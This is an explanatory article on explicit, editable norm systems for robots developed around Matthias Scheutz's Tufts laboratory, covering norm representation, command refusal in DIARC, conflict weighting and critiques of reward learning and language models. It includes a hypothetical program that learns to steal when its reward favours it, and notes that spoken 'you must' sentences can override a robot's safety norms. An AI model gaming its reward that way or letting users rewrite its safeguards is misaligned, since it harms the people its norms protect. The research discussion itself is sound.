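# Explicit norm systems and the case against language models as the source of a robot's norms

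## Why robots need norms, and two ways of supplying them

Robots that work among people in homes, hospitals and shops have to follow rules that nobody states to them. Since 2014, a group of researchers in robot ethics and human-robot interaction, centred on Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University in Massachusetts, has built robots that keep social and moral norms as explicit statements, which a program can reason with and a person can read and edit. Since 2023, members of the group and researchers close to it have objected to a newer approach, in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) supplies the norms from its training.

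Understanding a simple request can depend on an unstated norm. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) imagine a person in a shared kitchen who asks an assistant, "Can you pass me a mug?" Three mugs stand nearby, one clean and two with leftover coffee. The request doesn't specify which mug, but the speaker almost certainly wants the clean one, because people should use clean things when they drink or serve drinks. If the speaker were clearing up after an event, the same words would refer to the dirty mugs. A robot that could hear the request and grasp the mugs perfectly, but had no norm about clean and dirty crockery, would have no basis for choosing.

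People do rely on such norms, though less uniformly than the example suggests. Abrams and colleagues gave 210 participants short written scenes of this kind and asked which object the speaker meant. In serving scenes, 59 per cent of answers picked only the object the norm implied, 33 per cent picked it together with others, and 8 per cent left it out. Where norms competed, as when someone tidying a library must choose between dirty items on the floor and stray books, only 31 per cent picked the expected object alone. These figures somewhat overstate the norms' influence, since they cover only the 51 scenes, out of 120, in which the expected object won or tied for the most votes.

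### What a norm is

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform a certain action in a certain context. The instruction counts as a norm only if enough members of a community follow it and demand that other members do too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, whereas taking milk in it is only a common preference, because nobody insists that others do the same. Punishment often follows a violation, but the definition does not require it.

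Norms vary in how strongly they demand or forbid an action. Researchers call this strength deontic force, "deontic" meaning "to do with duty". English has one scale that runs from "suggested" to "required" and another from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in preliminary research Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on the order of such terms. In the notation of the 2019 paper, a norm is 𝔻(A, C), where A is the action, C is the context and 𝔻 is a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). For picking up a used mug, 𝔻 might be near 0 while one is serving coffee and near 1 while one is washing up. How many people comply is a separate quantity, because when a community's norms change, people sometimes go on demanding what fewer and fewer of them do.

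Norms depend on context more than the notation suggests. When the same researchers asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms people named applied to only one scene. Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, had speculated in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that people know more norms than words in their native language. If that is even roughly right, anyone who tries to write the norms down will have trouble with coverage, the share of situations for which a robot has a relevant norm.

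The definition also distinguishes complying with a norm from merely behaving as the norm requires. An agent represents a norm when it knows that others follow the instruction and demand that it be followed. It complies with the norm when it acts as it does because of those facts. A robot vacuum cleaner that stays out of the bedroom at night only because its battery runs out at nine is not complying with a norm. Much of the later dispute over language models is about whether their behavior has the kind of cause that compliance requires.

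Norms also differ from values. Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity apply to many actions in many settings, whereas a norm is an instruction for a particular setting. Scheutz draws on this difference in a 2024 Tufts Now interview, *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*. Researchers usually call the problem of keeping a machine's behaviour consistent with human values "value alignment". Scheutz prefers "norm alignment" because, he argues, machines have no values, and norms regulate life between people more than they express anyone's individual assessment. He gives the example of opening an umbrella in his office and holding it over his head during a meeting, which would violate social norms but nobody's values.

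The umbrella example is a good argument against the view that values alone are enough to guide a robot's behavior, but a weaker reason for dropping values altogether, and Scheutz's earlier work kept them. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) describes a norm system in which concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) implement broader principles (be polite to the elderly), which in turn implement abstract values such as respect and fairness. On that view, norm alignment is mostly a claim about where the engineering should start.

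### Moral competence

Norms are of little use to a robot that cannot apply them. Malle and Scheutz call the whole set of abilities involved moral competence, and they divide it into five elements. The foundation is a norm system and a moral vocabulary. The vocabulary consists of the words and concepts (such as "forbidden", "blame" or "excuse") that an agent uses to represent and discuss norms. The other three elements rest on these: moral cognition and affect, which means detecting violations, judging them and responding with fitting concern; moral decision making and action; and moral communication, which includes criticising others and justifying or apologising for one's own conduct.

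Judging a violation requires considering why the person acted as well as whether the act broke a rule. In one of Malle and Scheutz's examples, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, which about three quarters of people judge to be intentional. If Sharon was homeless and needed a shirt, the act seems more clearly intentional because there was a reason to steal. If Sharon forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, the act was an accident and deserves less disapproval, although the norm and the visible behaviour are the same.

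*Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) describes a case that involves both decision and communication. A care robot looks after a largely immobile patient who wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot is obliged to keep the patient's pain low and to get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any drug, but its connection to the supervisor is down. The drug would do no harm. The robot will break an obligation whatever it does, and a human carer in its place would expect to have to justify the choice afterwards.

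Malle and Scheutz present the five elements as a description of what ordinary people expect of one another, not of what morality requires. They also separate competence from moral agency, a notion tied to consciousness, free will and the soul. A robot can therefore be partly competent, for instance if it can recognise a violation but cannot plan actions that avoid one. In their account, blame gives the violator reasons not to repeat the violation, so blaming a robot can regulate its behaviour only if the robot can take the blame into account in later choices.

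### Stored statements and trained models

One way to supply a robot with norms is to store each one as a separate statement. Scheutz told Tufts Now that he would begin with the law and larger principles, "don't kill, don't steal, be polite", and then adapt them to the culture and circumstances. Programmers don't have to enter every norm themselves. Malle and colleagues recommended in 2019 that robots start with a built-in set and extend it by taking instruction, by watching what people do and how they react to violations, and by asking when in doubt. The norms are explicit because each one, however the robot acquired it, is stored in a form that can be read, compared with others and changed.

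A language model is another source of norms. It is a neural network that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions are good. No one enters a norm about clean mugs, and the weights contain no separate entry for one. What the model learns about mugs comes from the recipes, etiquette columns and complaints about flatmates in its training text.

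Malle, who develops explicit norm systems, has also proposed that robots learn norms from the record of human culture. In Robohub, he suggested showing them "the human library of film and television", since no one could give them the years of home life that a child has. People would help with feedback and categorisation, and the robot would build up a large catalogue of normal behaviour, deviations and responses to deviations. Language models have since been exposed to human culture on a scale that few expected in 2015, but without building such a catalogue.

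Language models appeal to roboticists because they can suggest actions that a robot's planner lacks. Scheutz describes a hospital robot that has to fetch something from a supply closet and finds the door locked. A planner with no information about keys is stuck, whereas a language model can draw on the many descriptions in its training text of how people open locked doors. Those methods include asking a nurse for the key and forcing the lock, and the robot needs norms to determine which of them it may use in a hospital.

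On a robot, a language model may translate ordinary instructions into logical formulas or program code that the other software can execute, plan by breaking a task into steps, or carry on a conversation. In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) proposed using models in this way as temporary parts of a larger system. They called such a part a Scarecrow, after the brainless straw man in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, and expected researchers to replace at least some Scarecrows later with components built on firmer principles. *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Matuszek, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes other laboratories' use of models to draw up joint plans with people, tidy rooms on request and reason about social norms, though the last only "in a shallow way".

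The most recent systems give the model a larger role. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe a Google model as a "high-level brain" that talks with people, plans multi-step tasks and passes each step to a separate model that controls the motors. They report that it halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. An explicit system would derive this sort of decision from a stored norm. General-purpose models can also do this work. In *ATLAS* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is the agent for a Unitree G1 humanoid that picks up litter and carries boxes.

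The two sources can also be combined. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes plain-language house rules in the instructions that open every call to the model. These rules are explicit in that anyone can read and edit them, but whether and how they affect the robot's next action still depends on the model's weights.

### DIARC and the researchers around it

The explicit systems at the centre of the dispute run on DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection Cognition), a robot architecture, or software framework, that connects a robot's perception, language, memory, planning and action. *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC Architecture* (Scheutz, Briggs and colleagues, 2013) traces its public introduction to a 2005 robot competition, for which the laboratory had imagined a robot waiter. DIARC's components exchange logical representations,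 which later allowed the group to add norms as statements of the same kind. The system is laborious to set up because, as Williams and colleagues note, turning English into those representations takes many hand-coded rules. They suggest that a language model could help with this step.

Scheutz directs the Tufts laboratory and is also president and CEO of Thinking Robots, according to the speaker page of the Robotics Summit. Malle supplied much of the psychology. The US Office of Naval Research funded their joint work on moral competence, and Paul Bello, their co-author on the definition of norms, worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Scheutz has also often written with Thomas Arnold, Gordon Briggs and Vasanth Sarathy. The best-known figure outside Tufts is Tom Williams, who earned a doctorate there in 2017 and now runs a robotics laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines, according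 to the school's *Faculty Directory*. Ruchen Wen wrote a dissertation under Williams on morally and socially competent robots and then, according to Wen's *Curriculum Vitae*, joined the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where Cynthia Matuszek also works.

None of these critics wants to keep language models off robots altogether. *Autonomous AI-Enabled Robots need Ethical Guardrails with Guarantees*, from TU Wien CAIML, summarises a March 2025 lecture in Vienna in which Scheutz called it "dangerous and reckless" to let such models generate a robot's actions without any checks, but granted that they serve many useful purposes in robotic architectures. Williams and colleagues go further, accepting a model as a permanent component where it is the best parser available and meets the researcher's needs. The disagreement is about who or what has final authority over norms.

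Four demands recur in these researchers' work, although no single paper lists all four and the grouping is a reconstruction. Stability means that a robot applies the same norm in the same way whenever the relevant circumstances are the same, however the request is worded. Inspectability means that a person can find out which norms the robot holds before it acts on them, and can correct any that are wrong. Justification means that the robot, when asked why it did something, can cite the norm its action served or broke, and that this norm actually guided the choice. Accountability means that the real reasons for an action come out, that corrections take effect, and that a person or an organisation answers for the action and bears the consequences.

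## 2014 to 2020: how explicit norm systems store and apply norms

Suppose a pharmacist asks a robot in a hospital pharmacy to dispense a medicine, but the patient's record shows that this dose has already been given. The robot should do as the pharmacist asks, but it should also not give a patient the same dose twice. This invented case is simple enough to follow through every stage of an explicit norm system, from storing a norm to giving the reason for a refusal. The closest case in the group's own work is in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), where a nurse-assistant robot must ask for the chief physician's permission before it picks up pain medication.

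### The form of a stored norm

A stored norm has a context condition, an action or state, and a deontic operator, which marks the action as obligatory (O), forbidden (F) or permissible (P) in that context. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, write norms as if-then rules with the context on the left. In a shortened version of their notation, the two pharmacy norms are:

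N1: requested(m) ⟹ O dispense(m)

N2: received(m) ⟹ F dispense(m)

The letter m stands for any medicine. Under N1 the robot must dispense what the pharmacist has requested, and under N2 it must not dispense what the patient has already received. A program can match the left-hand sides against its stored facts, and a person reading the two lines can see that the norms could conflict, because both conditions can be true at once.

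These rules don't yet show which norm matters more. In 2020, Malle and colleagues proposed a format with five parts: the community that holds the norm, the context, the action, the deontic operator with its force, and the norm's prevalence, or how far the community complies with it. Force runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. The 2019 paper had used a scale from 0 to 1. For N2, the community might be the hospital's staff, the force −0.9 and the prevalence 0.99. N1 might have a force of +0.6. These numbers are invented too.

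### How context activates norms

A working hospital robot would need many more than two norms, and only a few of them would matter at any moment. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) ascribe four properties to the human norm system. People learn norms flexibly, although all norms share a general logical format. They store norms in a structured way. Context activates the relevant norms, and people keep updating what they have learned.

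Malle and colleagues reported in 2019 that the norms people listed for a picture of a library formed a network. People tended to mention the most widely shared norms first, which suggests that these norms make up the network's core. The paper also proposed that a robot start with its designer's figure for how many people obey a norm and keep revising that estimate.

The 2015 paper explores two models of how context activates norms, and the 2019 paper describes two ways a robot could use context to activate them. In one, the robot collects features of its surroundings until they make a particular context likely, and that context activates a whole set of norms. For example, shelves of labelled boxes, a counter and people in white coats would indicate a pharmacy, and the pharmacy's norms would become active together. In the other, individual features, such as a chair or somebody else's phone,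 activate their own norms, so the robot never has to decide what kind of place it is in. The right combination of norms results because the right features tend to occur together.

The pharmacy case fits activation by features better than activation by whole contexts. A patient's earlier dose appears in a record, but the room looks the same with or without it. If whole contexts activated norms, somebody would have to define a separate context for repeat requests. Malle and colleagues do something similar for their nurse-assistant robot, which should be quiet in a patient's room but announce itself when delivering medication. If features activate norms, the record entry activates N2 directly, provided that the robot checks the record.

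Malle and colleagues warned that even with the right norms active, comparing every possible course of action with every stored norm could quickly lead to a computational explosion. They suggested that a robot plan mainly from the prescriptions for its context and ask a question when a goal matches none of them. In the pharmacy, a robot using this shortcut would miss the problem, because its prescriptions call for dispensing requested medicines. It also has to check the prohibitions that concern the action it is about to take.

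### Getting the norms from people

To find out which norms a community holds, Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. For each picture, participants had a minute to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". They produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. Among the ten most common norms of each type for each of the eight scenes, 87.5 per cent of the prescriptions belonged to only one scene, compared with 46 per cent of the prohibitions. The group's earlier figure of 95 per cent therefore describes only prescriptions.

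In a second study, 100 people judged whether given actions were prescribed or prohibited in a scene. They recognised the scene's own prescriptions quickly and almost unanimously, but were slower and less reliable with prohibitions.

That is a problem for the pharmacy, where the more important norm is a prohibition. Watching people does not help much either. Malle and colleagues noted in 2019 that when people comply with a prohibition, there is usually no behaviour to observe. A robot could watch a well-run pharmacy for a year, never see a repeated dose, and still not know whether the staff forbid repeated doses or simply never have a reason to give one.

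The 2020 proposal is meant to make up for this in two ways. Designers would build a starting set of norms from surveys, training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. People would then correct it in what Malle and colleagues call a norm-learning game. A program with the robot's norms proposes a plan for a task, and a human teacher can reply that it has mistaken the context, that a norm is missing or that a norm has the wrong force. Because the game takes place in text or virtual reality, the program can propose forbidden actions without harming anyone, and the teacher can then name the prohibition. This was still a design in 2020, with its full test "yet to come".

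### Learning under uncertainty

People disagree about norms, and a robot that has heard from three people should be less sure of a norm than one that has heard from three hundred. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, therefore attach an interval [α, β] to each norm. It comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence. The lower end, α, measures the support for the norm, and β is 1 minus the support against it. An interval of [0, 1] means that there is no evidence either way, and [1, 1] means certainty. In the paper's library example, the ban on yelling has the interval [0.9, 1] and the ban on talking [0.3, 0.6]. With an interval added, the pharmacy's prohibition might read:

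N2: [0.95, 1] :: received(m) ⟹ F dispense(m)

The interval does not measure how binding a norm is. A robot could have overwhelming evidence for a weak norm, such as greeting the pharmacist in the morning, and little evidence for a serious one.

The learning algorithm takes one source of evidence at a time and forms a weighted average of the old interval and the new evidence:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × (α given the new evidence), where p₁ + p₂ = 1

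The same formula updates β. Suppose p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.1 and the robot starts from [0, 1]. If the first person it asks endorses the norm, the interval becomes [0.1, 1]. If the next person rejects the norm, the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. Each answer moves the interval towards 1 (yes) or 0 (no) and makes it 10% narrower.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm without a robot, using survey answers about whether six actions were permitted in a library and six in a boardroom. They simulated two learners that moved from the library into the boardroom. One always had the correct location, while the other's location was uncertain near the boardroom door. In the survey, 42 per cent of people said talking was permitted in the library. The first learner arrived at the interval [0.27, 0.64], which contains that figure. The second arrived at [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but misses the figure,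 because some of the boardroom evidence was counted towards the library. A narrow interval shows that a robot has a lot of evidence, but some of that evidence may belong to another context.

The intervals also show where evidence is missing. The survey had no data on drinking in the library, so the learner with location information kept the interval [0, 1] for it. A designer could use such an interval to signal that the robot should ask before acting.

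### From a command to a refusal

DIARC, the Tufts laboratory's robot architecture, applies norms when somebody gives the robot a command. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions for accepting a command. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be able to do it now, given its other goals. Its social role must oblige it to do what this speaker asks, and the task must not violate any normative principle.

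*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the conditions on role and permissibility. A robot that ignores roles will follow any stranger in the street who asks it to. If a contractor sends a robot for one more plank and it doesn't understand property, it may rip a board off the neighbour's fence.

In the pharmacy, the process begins when the pharmacist says, "Dispense the medicine." DIARC's language components turn the sentence into a logical statement of what the speaker wants, roughly want(pharmacist, did(self, dispense(m))). The dialogue component then asks the goal manager, which stores and runs the robot's action scripts, whether it has a script for dispensing. If it has none, the robot replies that it doesn't know how. If it has one, the belief component tries to derive that the robot should adopt the goal, using this rule:

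obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⟹ goal(α, φ)

An agent α adopts the goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. Obligations come from social roles. The robot must do what a supervisor wants, unless only administrators may set that goal. The pharmacist counts as a supervisor, so the obligation holds.

The 2015 system has only one principle that permits leaving a goal undone. If a goal may harm any agent, it is unsafe, and nobody has to pursue it. A designer would have to add a rule that a repeated dose may harm the patient. The robot could then derive that it does not have to dispense the medicine, and it would not adopt the goal. If the goal passed this check, the goal manager would try to carry it out and report any failure, such as an empty shelf, as the reason for a refusal.

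When an action could cause harm, the rule permits the robot not to act, and that permission cancels the obligation without forbidding the action. The rule treats all harms alike, so a possible bruise would release the robot from an urgent order just as a possible death would.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near an edge. The robot sat down and stood up on command, but when a person told it to walk forward, it refused because there was "no support ahead". When the person repeated the command, the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The reasons differed because the robot had accepted the first command as a goal and found the edge with its sonar only when it began the action. By the second command, the edge was among its stored facts, so the safety rule blocked the goal from the start. The person then promised to catch the robot. The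 safety rule allowed for exceptions, so the robot walked forward.

Briggs and Scheutz called these interactions proofs of concept. The programmers had also written by hand the function that finds the fact behind a refusal. In later demonstrations, the robot takes its reasons from the stored rules. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes a robot that refuses to hand over a mug. A stored rule makes it improper to use somebody's property without permission, and the robot cites the two conditions of that rule that apply: the mug belongs to Ravenna, and the robot needs Ravenna's permission. With the same method, the pharmacy robot would say, "I should not dispense the medicine because the patient has already received it."

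The later version checks the speaker's authority before it checks the robot's abilities. It can also be less trusting than the Nao was. A robot without rear sensors refused to walk backward even after a person assured it that the area behind it was safe, because it did not trust that speaker.

There is some evidence that people take a robot's refusal seriously. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a robot to knock down towers of cans, and the robot protested when they chose the red tower. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had used up its refusals. But a hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which did no moral reasoning of its own, so the results concern people's reactions, not the quality of the system.

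The tone of a robot's response also matters. In a further study, 58 people watched videos of a robot responding to a request for a hint in a board game or a request to look in an absent player's wallet. They found a sharp rebuke too harsh for the hint request. There was weaker evidence that they found a mild question not harsh enough for the wallet request. A robot that stores the strength of each norm can base its tone on it.

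All this assumes that the robot has a norm for the situation, and often it will not. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposed comparing a planned action with stored scenarios. In its example, a robot is about to bring a knife to a person in a kitchen and has three scenarios in memory: somebody attacks another person from behind with a baseball bat, somebody surprises another person with flowers, and somebody carrying a hot saucepan warns the people nearby. The attack is the closest match, with a similarity score of 0.4465, so the robot changes its plan and alerts the person before approaching. The saucepan then becomes the closest match, and the new plan passes. But the flowers scored 0.4285 in the first comparison, so a slightly different description of the scene could have put them ahead, and the robot would have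 approached with the knife unannounced.

### Weighing norms that conflict

The 2015 rule cannot weigh a small harm against an important duty, because it lets any danger cancel any order. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) developed a method that can weigh the two. They wanted to avoid the problems of two existing approaches. Logic-based systems suffer from "normative explosion", in which a conflict between norms lets a program derive that everything is obligatory, and they usually assume that the outcomes of actions are certain. Systems that learn from numerical rewards can handle chance, but they have no principled way to work out which normative alternatives exist.

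Their method writes norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The robot plans in a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability that each action will lead from one state of the world to another. In this form the pharmacy norms might be:

N1: always not (finished ∧ requested(m) ∧ ¬dispensed(m))

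N2: always not (dispensing(m) ∧ received(m))

N1 now forbids finishing the task before every requested medicine has been dispensed. N2 forbids dispensing a medicine the patient has already received. Each statement covers a whole course of events, so a planner can check an entire plan against it and count the violations.

When the robot cannot keep every norm, it looks for the plan with the lowest total cost of violation. According to Malle and colleagues, who summarised the method in 2019, the cost is greater for stronger norms and for violations that last longer. A simple formula has both features:

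cost of a plan = the sum, over all norms, of (weight of the norm × number of time steps in violation)

For simplicity, this example uses the size of a norm's deontic force as its weight, which is not Kasenberg and Scheutz's own formula. N1 therefore weighs 0.6 and N2 weighs 0.9. If the robot dispenses the medicine, it violates N2 once, for a penalty of 0.9. If it refuses, it violates N1 once, for a penalty of 0.6. The robot refuses because that penalty is lower.

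The formula counts only violations. Malle and colleagues explain that if it also gave credit for compliance, a robot could collect unlimited credit, because at any moment it is complying with countless prohibitions, such as those against crashing into things.

The robot could also point out the entry in the record and ask the pharmacist to confirm the request. That takes time, and the same paper suggests treating efficiency as one more norm, with a mild force such as 0.3. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the pharmacist withdraws the request, and that the robot refuses if the pharmacist insists. The expected costs are then:

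| Plan | Request unmet (0.6) | Repeated dose (0.9) | Delay (0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispense | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Refuse | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ask, then refuse if the pharmacist insists | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

Asking ranks highest among the plans, as most people would probably expect. If the pharmacist were more likely to insist than to withdraw the request, refusing immediately would rank higher.

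The result depends on how a norm counts violations over time as well as on its weight. N1 counts one violation, when the task ends. If it instead counted one for every minute that a requested medicine remained undispensed, the penalty for refusing would reach 1.2 after two minutes, more than the 0.9 for a repeated dose. The planner would then choose to give the patient the second dose, even though neither weight had changed. A person who inspected only the norms and their weights could easily overlook this.

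As a safeguard, Malle and colleagues suggested that a robot might have to consult a supervisor before trading norms off if the deontic force is below a threshold such as 0.5. They did not specify how this applies to prohibitions, whose force is negative. If the threshold applies to the signed value, every prohibition falls below it and the pharmacy robot would consult its supervisor. If it applies to the absolute value, the robot would ask about trivial conflicts and resolve the most serious ones alone.

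The weights can also be calculated from behaviour instead of set by a designer. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz present an algorithm that takes a set of norms and a record of an agent's behaviour and infers how important each norm was to that agent. If a pharmacy's staff cut corners, weights calculated from their behaviour would presumably reflect that.

Kasenberg and Scheutz used a simulated vacuum cleaner to test their method for resolving conflicts between norms. An earlier version of the paper, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), reports reasonable behaviour in all four scenarios and robust responses to "unlucky" outcomes, in which chance leads to a state the agent did not plan for. The test is a proof of concept and does not show how well the method would work with as many norms as a hospital needs.

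### Answering "why" and "what if"

A robot that plans with explicit norms can use the same norms to explain its plan. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that goes shopping. Its user wants a pair of glasses and a watch but has given it enough money for only one. The robot has a rule to leave the shop with everything, and a higher-priority rule not to leave with anything it has not bought. It therefore buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

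The user can then ask why the robot did not leave with everything. To answer, the system constructs an alternative plan in which the robot does so, and compares the violations in the two cases. The robot replies that it could have left with everything, but "that would have broken more important rules". If the user asks for details, the robot describes the alternative plan, names the rule it would have broken and says which violation is worse.

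Suppose the pharmacist asks why the robot did not dispense the medicine. The system finds the plan with the lowest penalty in which the robot dispenses it. That plan violates N2, with a penalty of 0.9, while the refusal violated N1, with a penalty of 0.6. The robot can answer, "I could have dispensed the medicine, but that would have broken a more important rule." If asked which rule, it can say that it would have dispensed a medicine that the patient had already received. If asked why that would have been worse, it can say that giving a repeated dose is worse than leaving a request unmet. Each answer comes from the norms and the comparison that the system used to choose its plan, although that alone does not make anyone answerable for the decision.

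The shopping robot ranks its rules instead of adding up weights. A strict ranking would help in the pharmacy because no amount of waiting could outweigh the ban on a repeated dose. Its drawback is that even a tiny breach of a higher rule outweighs any number of serious breaches of a lower one.

Turning logical formulas into natural English is a separate task. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for producing such explanations. People compared them with explanations from variants of the method, judging how intelligible they were, how well they helped people understand the agent, and how much people trusted it.

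The dialogue system handles "what if" questions in a similar way. If the user says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything," the robot makes a new plan without that rule and reports what it would have done and which rules it would have broken. The command "make it so" makes the hypothetical change real. The pharmacist could ask a "what if" question to find out what the robot would do without N2 before anyone decided to remove it.

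The language components accept only simple norms, which may contain one "always" or "eventually" and properties that each apply to only one thing. They could handle a ban on dispensing a medicine that this patient has received, but not a ban on giving one patient a medicine prescribed for another, because "prescribed for" relates two things. They also could not express that six hours must pass between doses. Other software would have to work out whether six hours had passed and supply the result as a simple fact.

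Users can also change the norms by talking to the robot, which could be dangerous in a pharmacy. A sentence that begins "you must" adds a norm, and Kasenberg and colleagues assume that new norms take priority over old ones. If the pharmacist responded to the refusal with "You must dispense the medicine", the new norm would outrank the ban on repeated doses. A sentence that begins "you may" removes a prohibition, so a pharmacist who had a good reason to allow one repeated dose could accidentally delete the ban for every patient. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that only trusted users should be able to remove norms and that some moral norms should perhaps be impossible to remove. Since the pharmacist would presumably be a trusted user, a pharmacy robot would also need a way to record a single exception.

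## 2017 to 2023: objections to learning values from data, and the gaps in explicit systems

Before language models were good enough to guide robots, the Tufts group argued against letting machines learn values from data, at that time through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns points to each step a program might take, and the program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most points. In IRL, the program instead watches somebody act, assumes that the behaviour is close to the best way of earning some reward, and infers that reward. It can then pursue the same reward, even in situations it has not observed.

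*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) attributes part of the interest in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to the difficulty of encoding moral principles formally, since IRL seemed to make such encoding unnecessary. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had recommended IRL in 2016 as a route to value alignment. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) replied in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that IRL could not achieve value alignment by itself.

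### What a reward leaves out

Arnold and colleagues imagine a program in a shop with $50 to spend. A trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the program, which can buy it, leave without it or steal it. The penalty for getting caught is 100 points. Buying brings a net gain of 30, while stealing brings 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing brings more than buying whenever that chance is below about 30 per cent. A program that learns from reward will then steal, and a second program that infers its reward by watching the first will learn to steal too.

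Arnold and colleagues admit that any learner that copies what it sees has this problem. They object to IRL in particular because the result is hard to correct, for instance by talking to the program. It has no stored rule about theft that anyone could discuss or change. The reward function also does not distinguish a crime from a purchase. Its numbers would be the same for a shop that let customers take what they like and occasionally billed one of them $100.

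The same norm can also lead to different behaviour. One carer holds the hand of a person in pain, and another calls a nurse. Both are responding to the person's pain, but a learner that considers only their movements would treat these responses as contradictory. Arnold and colleagues argue that people judge an action partly by the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms in play, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Preferences inferred from behaviour contain little of this information. Someone standing in a queue can explain that they want a ticket, or that this is how queues work, but a robot that had only learned to stand there could report nothing beyond what it had learned.

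A program also cannot safely learn by trial and error that an act nobody should commit even once, such as stabbing someone, is wrong, and it will rarely see such an act demonstrated. Norms exist partly so that nobody has to commit or witness these acts to learn that they are wrong.

### Norms that depend on the past

The 2017 paper also makes a mathematical argument in abstract symbols, which an invented example can illustrate. A hospital robot moves between a kitchen, a corridor and a patient's room under two norms. After leaving the kitchen, it must go through the corridor to the patient. After leaving the patient, it must go through the corridor and not straight back into the room. The correct turn in the corridor depends on where the robot came from.

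In standard IRL, the reward R(s, a, s′) depends only on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. For any such reward, there is a best policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. In the corridor, such a policy always turns the same way. A robot that always turned towards the patient would come out of the room and go straight back in, and one that always turned towards the kitchen would never deliver a meal. At best, the reward could be the same for both turns, which would give the robot no reason to take the correct one.

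Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a similar case in simulation. A care robot should help a person only while it has that person's consent, and the person signals only when they give or withdraw it. In the temporal logic that the group uses for norms, this comes to:

always (consent given ⟹ care at each next step, until consent withdrawn)

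always (consent withdrawn ⟹ no care at each next step, until consent given)

The state recorded the latest signal only at the moment it occurred, and each signal had a 10 per cent chance of occurring at any step. In each of 500 trials, a standard IRL program was given 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, then acted wrongly in between 30 and 70 per cent of steps, roughly as often as if it had tossed a coin.

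Kasenberg and colleagues agree that adding the missing fact to the state, so that it always shows whether the robot currently has consent, would work in this case. But a designer would have to know what to add, and they argue that knowing which parts of the past an unlearned norm will depend on is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording the whole past would also fail, because the same state would never recur and the learner could not generalise. The learner therefore needs a mechanism that adds only the history each norm requires. Kasenberg and colleagues' method does this, and they grant that a neural network with a memory might do it too, though in a form that people could not easily interpret.

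So the argument defeats a particular kind of reward function. It doesn't show that learning from data must fail.

### The hybrid of 2017

Arnold and colleagues proposed a program that still learns from reward, but pursues it only through actions that satisfy its explicit norms as far as possible. Their example is a three-by-three grid with two goals, the nearer of which is off limits. An ordinary learner heads for the nearer goal, while one with the norm takes the longer route. In the shop, a ban on leaving with unpaid goods would rule out theft however small the chance of getting caught. The group's weighted norms in temporal logic are part of the same line of work.

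The norms could come from spoken instruction or from examples. The 2018 paper describes a program that searches for a short logical formula that the observed behaviour satisfies much better than random behaviour would. This comparison is meant to exclude rules that anyone would follow by accident.

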